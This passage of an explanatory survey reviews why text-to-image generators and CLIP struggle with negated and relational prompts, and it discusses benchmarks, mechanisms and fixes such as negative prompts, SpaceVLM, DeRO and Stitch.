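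The cause is partly the thresholds, which the researchers set by hand. CLIP's values rarely reach 0.7, so a target counts as clearly present only if both other programs detect it. In the main experiment, R⁺ was below 0.7 for 72% to 74% of the open models' pairs, and most of these were left unclassified. With other thresholds, the unclassified share ranged from 10% to 97%. The annotators' ratings were also an imperfect standard, because agreement among the annotators was limited and one group of three used the rating scale inconsistently. They checked no pictures from closed models, so GPT-Image-1.5's lead is based on the automatic scores alone.

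### Under-suppression without inversion

A generator could also get negation backwards, drawing a lamp only when told to leave it out. Gautam and colleagues call this inversion and found almost none. Automatic labeling identified five cases across roughly 456,000 pairs from the open models, and annotators found three in their sample of 600.

Generators often draw the forbidden object but almost never invert the request, because inversion requires two errors in the same pair. The lamp must be missing from the picture that should contain it and present in the one that should not. A generator that draws whatever the prompt mentions makes only the second error.

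A generator that ignores "without" might draw the lamp in 99% of its pictures, whichever prompt it receives. If the two pictures in a pair are independent, both contain a lamp in 98% of pairs. About 1% of pairs have a lamp only in the positive picture and look like successes, and another 1% have one only in the negated picture and look like inversions. Inversions are therefore rare even though this generator ignores the negation.

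The automatic threshold made inversions even rarer. It required R⁺ to be at most 0.3, and only about 0.6% of pairs met that condition, so no more than that share could count as inversions. Without a threshold, between 4% and 8% of the open models' pairs scored below −0.10, meaning the target was somewhat more visible in the negated picture. Some of these differences are probably noise, since a single pair's score varies by about 0.05 from seed to seed.

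The near absence of inversion also leaves open whether mentioning an object makes it more likely to appear. Testing this requires a third prompt that doesn't mention the object, such as "an empty room" to compare with "an empty room with no elephants". Most generators would presumably draw no elephants for "an empty room", so any that appeared when the prompt said "no elephants" would be due to the mention. T2I-NSI compares only "with" and "without", and Elfatairy and colleagues list adding such a control prompt as future work. The colour results in NegT2IBench are the best hint in these two studies that a mention can have this effect.

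### Where negation works

Closed models have improved a great deal on negated prompts. Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2024), in *Negation blindness in large language models*, reported that GPT-4, Gemini and Copilot all failed to produce the right images for prompts with "no", and named the fault "The NO Syndrome". By July 2025, the computer scientist Ernest Davis was getting better results from GPT-4o, which he reports in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). The model correctly drew a violin with strings but no bridge on the first attempt, whereas in November 2024 ChatGPT had drawn the bridge three times in a row, even after corrections. When asked for a bicycle with no wheels, GPT-4o at first left the front wheel on. After one correction, the only problem Davis noted was with the chain.

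A larger test points the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, wrote 600 prompts covering many skills, including negation. One prompt, for a coat advertisement, describes a man who stands in heavy rain but does not have an umbrella. The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each requirement was met. The results for short English prompts include models released as late as 2026:

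| Model | Negation (%) | All skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.8 | 92.5 |
| "GPT-4o-1.5" (apparently GPT-Image-1.5) | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 85.7 | 92.7 |
| Nano Banana | 77.3 | 87.3 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 76.5 | 89.7 |
| MMaDA | 65.0 | 41.4 |
| FLUX.2 Dev | 64.6 | 84.8 |
| DALL·E 3 | 59.5 | 68.9 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 35.1 | 78.4 |
| Qwen-Image | 28.1 | 78.4 |

The best closed models satisfied more than 85% of the negated requirements. GPT-4o did about as well on long prompts, at 90.1%. Seedream improved from 35.1% in version 3.0 to 76.5% in version 4.5. Qwen-Image performed as well as Seedream 3.0 overall but did even worse on negation.

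MMaDA's 65.0% on negation is a reason for caution, because it matched FLUX.2 Dev's score even though MMaDA was one of the weakest models overall. The judge assessed each requirement separately, so a picture could get credit for leaving out an unwanted object even if much of the rest of the scene was missing too. Luck and omission probably explain part of MMaDA's score, but they are less likely to explain GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o also drew most of what the prompts asked for.

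These success rates are far higher than in T2I-NSI, where only 1.6% of GPT-Image-1.5's pairs counted as successes. T2I-NSI uses different prompts, and its automatic label is very strict, as the human ratings for the open models showed. Wang and colleagues' test doesn't pair each prompt with a positive counterpart, so an image can pass when the target would have been absent anyway. The true success rate for ordinary requests probably lies between the two tests' figures and depends heavily on the scene. In both tests, GPT-Image-1.5 handled negation better than the open models.

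Published evidence on plain "no X" prompts is scarce for the newest closed models. *GenOlympiad* (2026) covers GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, but tests broader skills such as text fidelity and counterfactual instructions. The seven-legged spider provides some evidence for ChatGPT Images 2.0. When Keleher asked the model to correct the missing leg, it drew a spider with five legs and left a small piece of the leg that should have gone.

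## Why negation gets lost between the caption and the picture

Generators and text encoders learn to link words to visual features from captioned pictures, and people seldom write captions about what a picture lacks. A photograph of a bare desk might be captioned "my new desk", but hardly ever "a desk without a lamp". *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation terms in 2.91 million captions, or 0.704%, of LAION-400M, a public collection of 414 million captioned pictures that developers have used to train open versions of CLIP. These terms made up 0.083% of all the words in the captions.

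Even from these captions, a model can often learn nothing about absence. One, for a rib recipe, says the cook "will NOT fail", and another explains how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings". Neither failure nor lost settings would be visible in the picture. Park, Lee and colleagues give examples of such mismatches but don't report how common they are, so 0.704% is best read as an upper limit on the share of useful captions. OpenAI has not released the data used to train the original CLIP, so the figure is only indirect evidence about that model.

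### What matching pictures to captions rewards

CLIP's training program takes a batch of pictures with their captions, turns each picture and each caption into a vector, and computes a similarity score for every combination. For picture i, the training error is

error = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

Here sᵢᵢ is the picture's score with its own caption, and the sum is over all captions in the batch. The error is small when the picture's own caption scores far above the rest.

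Suppose a training batch contains a picture with the caption "a desk without a lamp". If the other captions are about buses, giraffes and birthday cakes, the word "desk" is enough to find the right one. "Without" matters only if the batch also contains a caption such as "a desk with a lamp". An encoder that ignored "without" would give both desk captions the same score, so the correct caption would get a probability of about 1/2 and the error would be log 2, or 0.69. If this happened to one picture in 10,000, ignoring negation would raise the average error by only 0.00007. The word "lamp" helps far more often, because a picture whose caption mentions a lamp usually shows one.

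In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) say that CLIP behaves like a "bag of words" partly because such contrasting captions are rare. CLIP responds mainly to which words a sentence contains, and much less to how they fit together. Training a diffusion model on similar captions should have much the same effect, because predicting a lamp whenever the caption mentions one nearly always reduces the error.

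### NegBench

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) measured the consequences with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples based on photographs, videos and medical scans. In one task, a model searches for pictures that match a query such as "a beach with no people". In the other, it scores four descriptions of a picture, only one of which is true, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. The descriptions follow three templates: the picture includes A, it does not include B, or it includes A but not B. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

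Most CLIP models scored at or slightly above 25%. The best result was 39%, from OpenAI's CLIP on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help, and two newer models of the same general type did no better.

On another photo collection, VOC2007, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true description was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was purely negative. A score of 3% is far worse than guessing, so the errors must be systematic. If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, a model that matches content words will choose the false description "This image does not include a dog" over the true one, "This image does not include a cat", because only the false one mentions something in the picture. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models frequently made this mistake, and they call the underlying tendency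 affirmation bias.

Negation reduced accuracy less in the search task. CLIP ranked the right picture among its top five for 54.8% of the original COCO captions and 48.0% of the captions with a negated statement added. Most of the caption still describes the picture, so a model can often find the right picture without using the negation.

Alhamoud and colleagues also compared the vectors for sentences with and without negation. The two kinds overlapped in CLIP but were clearly separate in an encoder trained only on text. This suggests that CLIP's weakness comes from learning language by matching it to images. But generators with stronger text encoders than CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Qwen-Image, still often draw what the prompt excludes.

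### Information that CLIP encodes but hardly uses

Two studies found that CLIP's text encoder retains some information about the word "no", despite CLIP's poor scores. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) gave CLIP pictures, each with one true and one false sentence, such as "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true sentence higher 68.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

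Researchers used causal tracing to find where the encoder processes "no". They ran the encoder on the negated sentence and stored its vector for every word position at every layer. Then they ran it on the plain sentence, swapped in one stored vector and measured how much the sentence's score with a picture changed. Suppose a picture of giraffes scores 25 with the plain sentence and 23 with the negated one. If swapping in one vector lowers the plain sentence's score to 23.5, that vector accounts for 1.5/2, or 75%, of the effect of "no".

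In the examples that CLIP got right, the effect stayed mostly at the position of "no" through the first few layers. At layer 4 of 12 it moved to the end of the sentence, from which CLIP takes its summary vector. A few attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention weights, gave "no" much more weight than "some", and the strongest of them was also in layer 4.

These heads gave "no" the same extra weight when CLIP got the answer wrong, so too little attention to the word doesn't explain the errors. Some errors may come from the picture instead. CLIP's accuracy was 85% when the object was present and covered at least a tenth of the image. Causal tracing only works when there is an effect to trace, and Quantmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that it can't explain why CLIP succeeds on only some examples.

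Sammani and colleagues had a language model write negated versions of 4,000 captions, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the originals from the negated versions using CLIP's internal vectors. At layer 4, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on new captions for all three versions of CLIP they tested. They conclude that information about negation is present in CLIP but "not well activated".

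The classifier needs only a trace of words like "no" and "without" to reach 99%, and it doesn't have to identify what they exclude, so the result doesn't show that CLIP understands negated sentences. For CLIP to find pictures of "a kitchen with no fridge", its final vector for that phrase must match pictures without fridges better than pictures with them. A vector can carry a trace of "no" that a classifier detects easily but that has little effect on this match. Similarly, Yue and Vance could read the order of large numbers from the vectors that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives, but those numbers had no consistent effect on how many objects appeared in the picture.

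Sammani and colleagues then tried to make CLIP use the information by steering it. They added a small amount of the direction the classifier had learned to the vectors at every layer. On 900 short queries, the share of top search results that satisfied the whole query rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B. A version of CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues had retrained on negated captions reached 53.1%, and it did slightly better than the steered model when two smaller models were the judges. Steering therefore lets CLIP use more of the information without retraining, but nearly half of the top results still didn't satisfy the whole query.

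### Negative prompts

Many diffusion programs let users avoid written negation altogether. A user who wants a desk without a lamp types "a desk" as the main prompt and "lamp" as the negative prompt. The program then makes one change to the guidance rule. As *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) explains, the negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in both places where it occurs:

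guided prediction = prediction with the negative prompt + w × (prediction with the prompt − prediction with the negative prompt)

In the earlier guidance example, with w at 7.5, predictions of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it gave a guided value of 0.95. Suppose that prompt was "a desk" and the network predicts 0.40 for the same entry when given "lamp". With "lamp" as the negative prompt, the result is 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.35, so guidance lowers the entry instead of raising it. If the prediction for "lamp" were 0.20, the same as for the empty prompt, the result would still be 0.95. The negative prompt therefore changes only the entries where the predictions for "lamp" and the empty prompt differ.

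Multiplying out the brackets gives 7.5 times the prediction for "a desk" minus 6.5 times the prediction for "lamp". In the Bayesian reading of guidance, this favours pictures that are likely given "a desk" and unlikely given "lamp". No part of the program has to interpret a negation, because the user has already done so by putting "lamp" in the second field. The text encoder receives the plain word, and the formula supplies the minus sign. Typing "no lamp" there would be a mistake, because an encoder that understood the phrase would steer the program towards lamps.

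*Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that negative prompts take effect late. The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 2 for 30 steps and tracked which parts of the picture attended to each word. In a picture of a woman, the word "glasses" in the main prompt was linked to her face within the first four steps. When "glasses" was in the negative prompt, the link did not appear until the eighth step. The network computes a separate prediction for each prompt, so the negative prompt has no face to act on until the main prompt has produced one. After that, the two predictions can cancel each other where the glasses would form. If this happens too late, the object is nearly complete and only its details change.

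Using a negative prompt too early can create the unwanted object. When Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for only the first three steps, glasses appeared in a picture that otherwise had none. They explain that subtracting an object's outline from a plain background leaves a pattern of the same shape, which later steps can turn into the object.

In a larger test with prompts from six datasets, negative prompts removed the target object 54% to 63% of the time according to GPT-4V and 65% to 80% according to people, depending on the steps at which the program applied the negative prompts. Limiting the negative prompt to steps 5 to 15 preserved more of the original picture.

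### Where negative prompts fail

This method does not work with some fast generators. Developers have trained models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to finish a picture in one to eight steps, and these models normally run without guidance, so there is no empty prompt to replace. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2025) turned guidance on for a four-step picture of a Canadian winter landscape, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake remained, and the colours were badly oversaturated.

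Negative prompts also have trouble with an essential part of something the user wants, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Pictures of wheels often show bicycles, so steering away from "wheels" also steers away from much of what makes a picture look like a bicycle. At the same time, the main prompt keeps making wheels more likely. Guo and Du used a language model to write 200 difficult pairs of this kind and had the vision-language model Llama 4 Maverick judge the pictures:

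| Method (2025) | Wanted object present (%) | Unwanted part absent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model, no negative prompt | 99.0 | 19.5 |
| Negative prompt with ordinary guidance, 28 steps | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| Value sign flip, quality setting | 98.0 | 42.0 |
| Value sign flip, strong setting | 87.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-Image, negation written in the prompt | 99.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Image, negative prompt | 97.3 | 19.0 |
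| Nano Banana | 98.5 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o | 97.8 | 70.5 |

With Qwen-Image, moving the exclusion from the main prompt to the negative prompt nearly doubled the success rate, but four in five pictures still showed the unwanted part.

Value sign flip, Guo and Du's own method, gives the attention operation a way to subtract a word, which it normally lacks. The method puts the tokens of both prompts into the same operation and reverses the sign of the unwanted tokens' values:

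mixture for a region = Σ (weight × value) over wanted tokens − α × Σ (weight × value) over unwanted tokens

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction. The keys keep their original sign, so a region where an umbrella is forming still matches the word "umbrella" and gives it a large weight. The method therefore subtracts most where the unwanted object is starting to appear and has little effect elsewhere. When Guo and Du reversed the sign of the whole text vector, which also changed the keys, the method had almost no effect.

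Value sign flip works in few-step models and takes about three seconds per picture. Its strong setting removes more unwanted parts but loses the wanted object more often. People checked only ten of the prompts, so the comparison depends mainly on the automatic judge. GPT-4o did better than any version of the method, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about it to explain why.

### Retraining on negated captions

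Researchers can make up for a shortage of useful captions with negation by adding more to the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues gave a language model a caption and had it name an object that might plausibly be in the picture. After a vision-language model confirmed that the object was missing, the language model added its absence to the caption. Plausible objects worked better than random ones. In a test of choosing between sentences with and without "no", one version of CLIP scored 80.2% after training with plausible objects and 73.8% with random ones.

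Park, Lee and colleagues also converted questions with the answer "no" into captions, bringing their total to 229,000 examples. They fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on these and put it into two generators without retraining the rest of either one. On 107 negated prompts, the share of pictures that showed the subject without the excluded content rose from 29.5% to 44.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 30.8% to 42.1% for SDXL. These gains show that part of the problem lies in the encoder, and that the rest of the generator can make some use of a better one. But more than half of the pictures still failed, and SDXL became slightly worse at following prompts in general. The same kind of swap made no clear difference to Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the colours, materials and positions in NegT2IBench.

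The improvement may also not carry over to other tests of negation. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) reports that the retrained encoder scored 29.8% on NegBench's COCO questions, while an unmodified CLIP of the same size scored 41.4%.

Alhamoud and colleagues retrained CLIP on a much larger set of about 30 million negated captions. Its score on the COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and it did almost as well at ordinary image search as a CLIP retrained on the original captions. Adding multiple-choice training raised the score to 54.4%, but that training closely resembles the test, and it lowered ordinary search performance by about four points.

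### Separating what to show from what to leave out

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that retraining alone can't solve the problem, because "not a cat" fits countless different pictures and no single vector can be close to all of them. They also offer a proof that no vector can reliably score every picture without a cat above every picture with one. But they overlook negative scores, which means a vector that points directly away from "cat" could rank all the cat pictures last. Their own method, SpaceVLM, also represents each request with a single vector.

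SpaceVLM uses a language model to split a request such as "a dog but not on grass" into two positive descriptions, one of the wanted content and one of the unwanted. CLIP encodes these as vectors a and n, each of length 1, and the method combines them:

d = [sin(α + θ/2) × a − sin(α − θ/2) × n] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between a and n, and α is an angle that sets how similar a picture must be to count as a match. If the similarity between a and n is 0.8 and the threshold for a match is 0.9, the new vector is about 1.16a − 0.21n. Its similarity to the unwanted description, n, is 0.72, compared with 0.8 for a, and its similarity to the wanted description, a, is still 0.99.

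This small change raised CLIP's score on NegBench's COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%, and on VOC2007 questions with a purely negative answer from 3% to 84.2%. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues also tried SpaceVLM in GALIP, an older type of generator that represents the whole prompt as a single CLIP vector. On the 107 prompts from *Know "No" Better*, the share of fully correct pictures rose from 27.3% to 59.7%. SpaceVLM doesn't yet work with Stable Diffusion and similar models, which use a separate vector for each token.

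CLIPGlasses, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *Not Just What's There*, leaves CLIP unchanged and adds two small networks. One extracts the negated content from the sentence's vector, and the other sets a strength λ:

score = similarity to the whole sentence − λ × similarity to the negated content

CLIPGlasses was 96.56% accurate on new examples from the dataset it was trained on, but only 34.51% accurate on NegBench's COCO questions. A retrained version of CLIP scored 99.70% and 25.70% on the same two tests, so CLIPGlasses generalised better. Its score on the COCO questions is still lower than the 39% that Alhamoud and colleagues measured for unmodified CLIP, although the two studies' set-ups may differ. CLIPGlasses keeps nearly all of CLIP's ordinary ability to classify images. Xiao and colleagues tested it only on matching and classifying images, not on generating them.

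A method from October 2026, DeRO, works with current diffusion models. In *Negation without Confusion*, Park, Singh and colleagues give the example of "a shoe without laces". A language model writes one set of prompts about shoes with laces and another about shoes that have none, such as "a slip-on shoe with a clean seamless upper". A mathematical technique called singular value decomposition then finds the main direction shared by the vectors in each set. If S keeps only the part of a vector along the wanted direction and B keeps only the part along the unwanted one, the new vector for the original prompt x is

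new x = (1 − B)Sx + S(1 − B)x

The first term keeps the wanted part, then removes any remaining laces from it. The second term applies the same steps in reverse order, and Park, Singh and colleagues use it to restore the style of the original prompt.

DeRO raised the average score on the paper's 480 prompts from 0.46 to 0.60 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.51 to 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3, 0.48 to 0.52 for SDXL and 0.66 to 0.84 for Flux.1. The method in *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025), which steers the attention outputs away from a negative prompt, reached 0.83 on Flux.1. DeRO did better than that method on prompts with "empty" but worse on prompts with "no", where it scored 0.80 against 0.94. DeRO also lowered Flux.1's score on prompts with "missing" from 0.85 to 0.77. SpaceVLM and DeRO both use a language model to interpret the negation and write positive descriptions for the encoder,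 so their gains don't mean that the encoder or the generator has learned what "without" means.

### Describing the scene positively

Users can also do this rewriting themselves. Ideogram's *Handling Negatives*, a guide to its image generator, warns that "a man without a beard" may produce a man with a beard. It advises describing what should appear instead, such as "an empty beach at sunrise" for a beach without people, or "a smooth, featureless face" for a robot with no eyes. Ideogram's Magic Prompt feature often makes such changes automatically.

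The guide gives no success rates, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Gautam and colleagues found that antonyms influenced open-weight models more than "not" or "without", though their effect was still small. But in Park, Singh and colleagues' test, unmodified Flux.1 had an average score of 0.45 on prompts with "empty" and 0.76 on prompts with "no", although the scenes also differed. Some of Guo and Du's main prompts already used words such as "empty" or "exposed" to imply that a part was missing, yet without a negative prompt the part was absent from only 19.5% of the pictures.

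Using positive wording instead of a negation probably works best when it describes a familiar sight, such as a bald head or a pedestrian street, but there is no everyday positive description of a bicycle without wheels.

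## Relations: who does what to whom, and where

A user can sometimes replace a negation with a positive description, but removing a relation from a request changes what the picture should show. Relational instructions can specify positions, actions, or which property belongs to which object, as in "a red cup beside a blue book". Researchers use the term "attribute binding" for matching properties to the right objects.

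A generator is unlikely to get a relation right by luck when the reverse is more familiar. "A horse riding an astronaut" contains the same words as "an astronaut riding a horse". If a generator ignored word order, its scores on the two prompts could add up to at most 100%, as with "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". For example, if it always put the astronaut on the horse, it would score 100% on the familiar prompt and 0% on the other. A high score on the familiar prompt alone is therefore no evidence that the generator used the word order.

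### Early tests

In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) tested DALL·E 2 on 15 relations, such as "on", "under" and "pushing". They combined these with randomly chosen objects and characters to make 75 prompts, and 169 people selected the pictures that matched each prompt. On average, people accepted only 22% of the pictures. They accepted 87% for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". DALL·E 2 drew a spoon in a cup easily but failed to draw a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman conclude that it probably succeeded with the spoon in a cup because it had seen many similar images, not because it had learned what "in" means.

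VISOR, another benchmark from 2022, tests only positions, combining every pair of objects on its list with every position word. A year later, Ghosh and colleagues included both positions and colours in GenEval. The best open model they tested placed two objects correctly in 15% of pictures and gave two objects the right colours in 35%. The 15% score is not evidence that the model followed position words, because a generator that always drew both objects side by side in random order would score about 25%, passing half of the "left" and "right" prompts and none of the "above" and "below" ones.

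Part of the problem was the text encoder, since CLIP treats captions much like bags of words. Winoground tests for this by having a model match two pictures with two captions that differ only in word order. Marcus and Davis (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, cite a comparison in which neither CLIP nor any similar model did significantly better than chance. ARO, a larger test that rearranges the words within captions, showed the same weakness. Such an encoder gives the rest of the generator almost no information to distinguish the horse's role from the astronaut's.

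### From two objects to four

Generators now do far better on simple positions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports that its generator of the same name scores 85% on GenEval's position prompts and 71% on its two-colour prompts, compared with 75% and 61% for GPT-Image-1.

These scores don't carry over to slightly longer requests. *Stitch* (Bader, Pach and colleagues, 2025) extends GenEval's position task in a benchmark called PosEval. Some of its prompts link three or four objects by several relations. Others define one position in terms of another, such as a dog "on the same side of" a bench as a cat. BLIP3-o placed two objects correctly 87% of the time, but three objects only 15% and four 2%. If it had handled each relation independently at its two-object rate, it would have passed about 76% of the three-object prompts (0.87²). Qwen-Image scored lower than BLIP3-o with two objects (76%) but higher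 with three (40%) and four (21%). Bader and colleagues suggest that some models have overfitted to the test's familiar format. Qwen-Image also dropped to 49% when a prompt expressed the position as a negation.

### Whose left?

Word order affects position even when a prompt doesn't mention one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, gave nine models prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing". The models usually drew whatever the prompt named first on the left. Zhang and colleagues measured the imbalance as

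score = 100 × |L − R| / (L + R)

where L and R are the numbers of pictures with the first-named subject on the left and on the right. GPT-Image scored 86.4, which means that about 93% of its pictures had the same order. Captions on the web also tend to name the left-hand subject first, so this is probably a learned default.

The default of placing the first-named item on the left can override well-known layouts, such as a clock face with the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right. The original Nano Banana got 93% of such layouts right when the prompt named the left-hand item first, but 18% when it named the right-hand item first. These prompts relied on convention and didn't state the positions, so the result doesn't show that the model ignores an explicit "left". A fair test of explicit positions needs both "a cat to the left of a dog", which agrees with the default, and "a cat to the right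 of a dog", which goes against it.

"Left" can also be ambiguous, because the left hand of a person facing the viewer is on the right side of the picture. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair describe the same layout, one using the viewer's directions and the other using those of a person or object in the scene. A picture counted as correct only if both the placement and the facing direction were right. GPT-Image-2's accuracy fell from 68% on the first kind of prompt to 38% on the second. Seedream 5.0 Pro, the best model on the second kind, fell from 64% to 44%.

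When a prompt meant an object's own left, the models usually used the left of the picture instead if the two differed. When the two matched, the 22 models placed the other object correctly 61% of the time on average, close to the 66% they achieved with the viewer's directions. When the two were opposite, accuracy was 19%. The models could draw these layouts, since they got 69% right when the prompts used the viewer's directions. In 74% of the opposite cases where the scoring program could locate the objects, the model had used the picture's left. The scoring program agreed with people on 87% of a sample, so its errors are unlikely to explain the gap.

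### Colours on the wrong object

Marcus and Davis noticed that DALL·E 2 generally showed a requested feature somewhere in the picture, but not always on the right object. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish swapping, in which two objects exchange colours, from leakage, in which a colour appears on something in the background.

Attention is a plausible cause of both errors. The attention formula doesn't attach "red" to "cup", so that connection has to come from the vectors. In the earlier prompt, "a red cup beside a blue book", a region where the cup is forming might match "cup" with a score of 3, "red" with 2, and "blue" and "book" with 1 each. The exponentials in the formula turn these scores into weights of 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%.

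Now suppose "blue" also scores 2, either because the cup and the book still overlap in the blurry early picture or because the text encoder has blended the two phrases. "Red" and "blue" then get 20% each. Their attention maps, which show how much weight each word gets in each region, overlap on the cup, so the cup may come out blue.

Stitch, the method that Bader and colleagues present alongside PosEval, keeps the objects apart while they form:

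1. A language model splits the request into a short prompt for each object and one for the background. It also assigns each object a box.
2. For the first 10 of 50 steps (6 for Qwen-Image), the generator draws each object separately. Attention masks set the weight between the inside and outside of a box to zero where information could leak.
3. The program cuts out the unfinished objects, using an attention head whose weights outline the foreground, and places them on the background.
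4. The generator completes the picture with the full prompt and no masks.

The cup's own prompt doesn't contain "blue" or "book". In the example, "cup" and "red" would therefore share all the weight, at 73% and 27%. These are the percentages of correct pictures on PosEval:

| Model (2025) | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects | Relative positions | Two coloured objects in position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
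| FLUX.1 Dev | 22 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| FLUX.1 Dev with Stitch | 70 | 44 | 38 | 48 | 44 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 34 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Stitch | 53 | 22 | 12 | 27 | 37 |
| Qwen-Image | 76 | 40 | 21 | 10 | 61 |
| Qwen-Image with Stitch | 87 | 67 | 61 | 43 | 77 |

The last column measures position as well as colour, because a picture also fails if the objects are in the wrong places. Dividing its scores by the two-object scores roughly corrects for this. The ratio rises from 47% to 70% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 80% to 89% for Qwen-Image, so separating the objects probably improved their colours. For FLUX.1 Dev it falls from 68% to 63%, which suggests its gain came from better positions.

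Cutting out the objects makes the pictures more coherent but the placement less accurate. Without that step, FLUX.1 Dev placed two objects correctly 81% of the time, but people judged that about a third of the pictures looked like separate images side by side. With it, accuracy was 70% and only 5% of the pictures looked that way.

### When the familiar roles win

A layout program can place a mouse behind a cat, but a chase also depends on which way the animals face and how they move. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions in a familiar direction, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and in reverse. An automatic measure scored how well each picture fitted its prompt and the opposite prompt. For familiar prompts, DALL·E 3's pictures scored 88 for the requested direction and 61 for the reverse. For reversed prompts, they scored 69 for the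 requested direction and 85 for the familiar one. All five standard models tested favoured the familiar direction.

Malakouti and Kovashka report that models failed to draw a mouse chasing a cat but could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so rarity alone doesn't explain the failure. They argue that the familiar reverse competes with the request, since training data contain many cats chasing mice but few boys chasing mice.

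Fine-tuning SDXL on scenes that teach each role separately, such as a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat, shrank the gap in favour of the familiar direction from 23 points to 8. Nearly all of the change came from a lower score for the familiar direction, while the score for the requested one rose only from 57 to 58. People nonetheless preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original SDXL's in 69% of comparisons. The automatic score may favour familiar scenes, in which case it would understate the improvement and exaggerate the original bias.

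Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, relied on human judgements instead. On Conwell and Ullman's prompts, with some changes in wording, DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 on every relation. Average agreement for "on", "in" and "near" rose from below 40% to above 80%. But DALL·E 3 did worse when the researchers reversed the roles, especially with "chasing". Reversing them made almost no difference for "near" and "touching", as expected, since these relations mean the same in both directions.

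Fu and colleagues also used GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt was as a sentence. The correlation between this likelihood and people's agreement was only 0.09. This is weak support for the idea that models simply fail on unlikely prompts, but it is compatible with Malakouti and Kovashka's explanation, because an odd sentence may have no familiar reverse to compete with it.

### Marcus's argument

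Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, considers such errors evidence of a deeper fault. In 2022, Google announced that its generator Imagen had a "deep level of language understanding". Marcus, in *Horse rides astronaut*, disputed this with an argument that has four premises:

1. Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but it failed in all four attempts that Marcus had found at a horse riding an astronaut.
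2. It was nevertheless able to draw the second scene. Behnam Neyshabur, a Google scientist, obtained it by asking for a horse riding "on shoulders of" an astronaut.
3. A system that draws a scene in response to one wording, but not to another that is just as sensible, doesn't understand the second wording.
4. Imagen has no step that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, so even its success with the familiar prompt may come from something closer to keyword matching.

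Marcus concludes that Imagen lacked compositional understanding, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are combined. Marcus had no access to Imagen and acknowledged that the analysis rested on other people's examples.

The third premise treats understanding as all or nothing. Suppose that, before accounting for the roles in the prompt, a model favours the astronaut on top by 100 to 1. If "riding" shifts the odds towards the horse by a factor of 10, the model still favours the astronaut by 10 to 1. If "on shoulders of" shifts them by a factor of 1,000, it favours the horse by 10 to 1. This model makes some use of the grammar in both prompts, yet it would produce the results that Marcus describes. Marcus rejects a strong expectation as the explanation because Imagen could draw the scene when the wording changed, but the new wording may just have been a stronger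 cue.

The fourth premise is also weaker now. Language models handle reversed roles in text without a separate parser, and some newer image generators use them as text encoders. The argument still shows that a user couldn't rely on Imagen to interpret a clear sentence correctly, whatever "understanding" means.

### Improvement on the same prompts

The blogger Scott Alexander expected better models to solve the problem. In June 2022, Alexander bet a reader that by June 2025 a generator would satisfy at least three of five fixed prompts, such as an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. One fully correct picture out of ten was enough to pass a prompt. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the results over time:

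| Date | Generator | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL·E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander's own estimate) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

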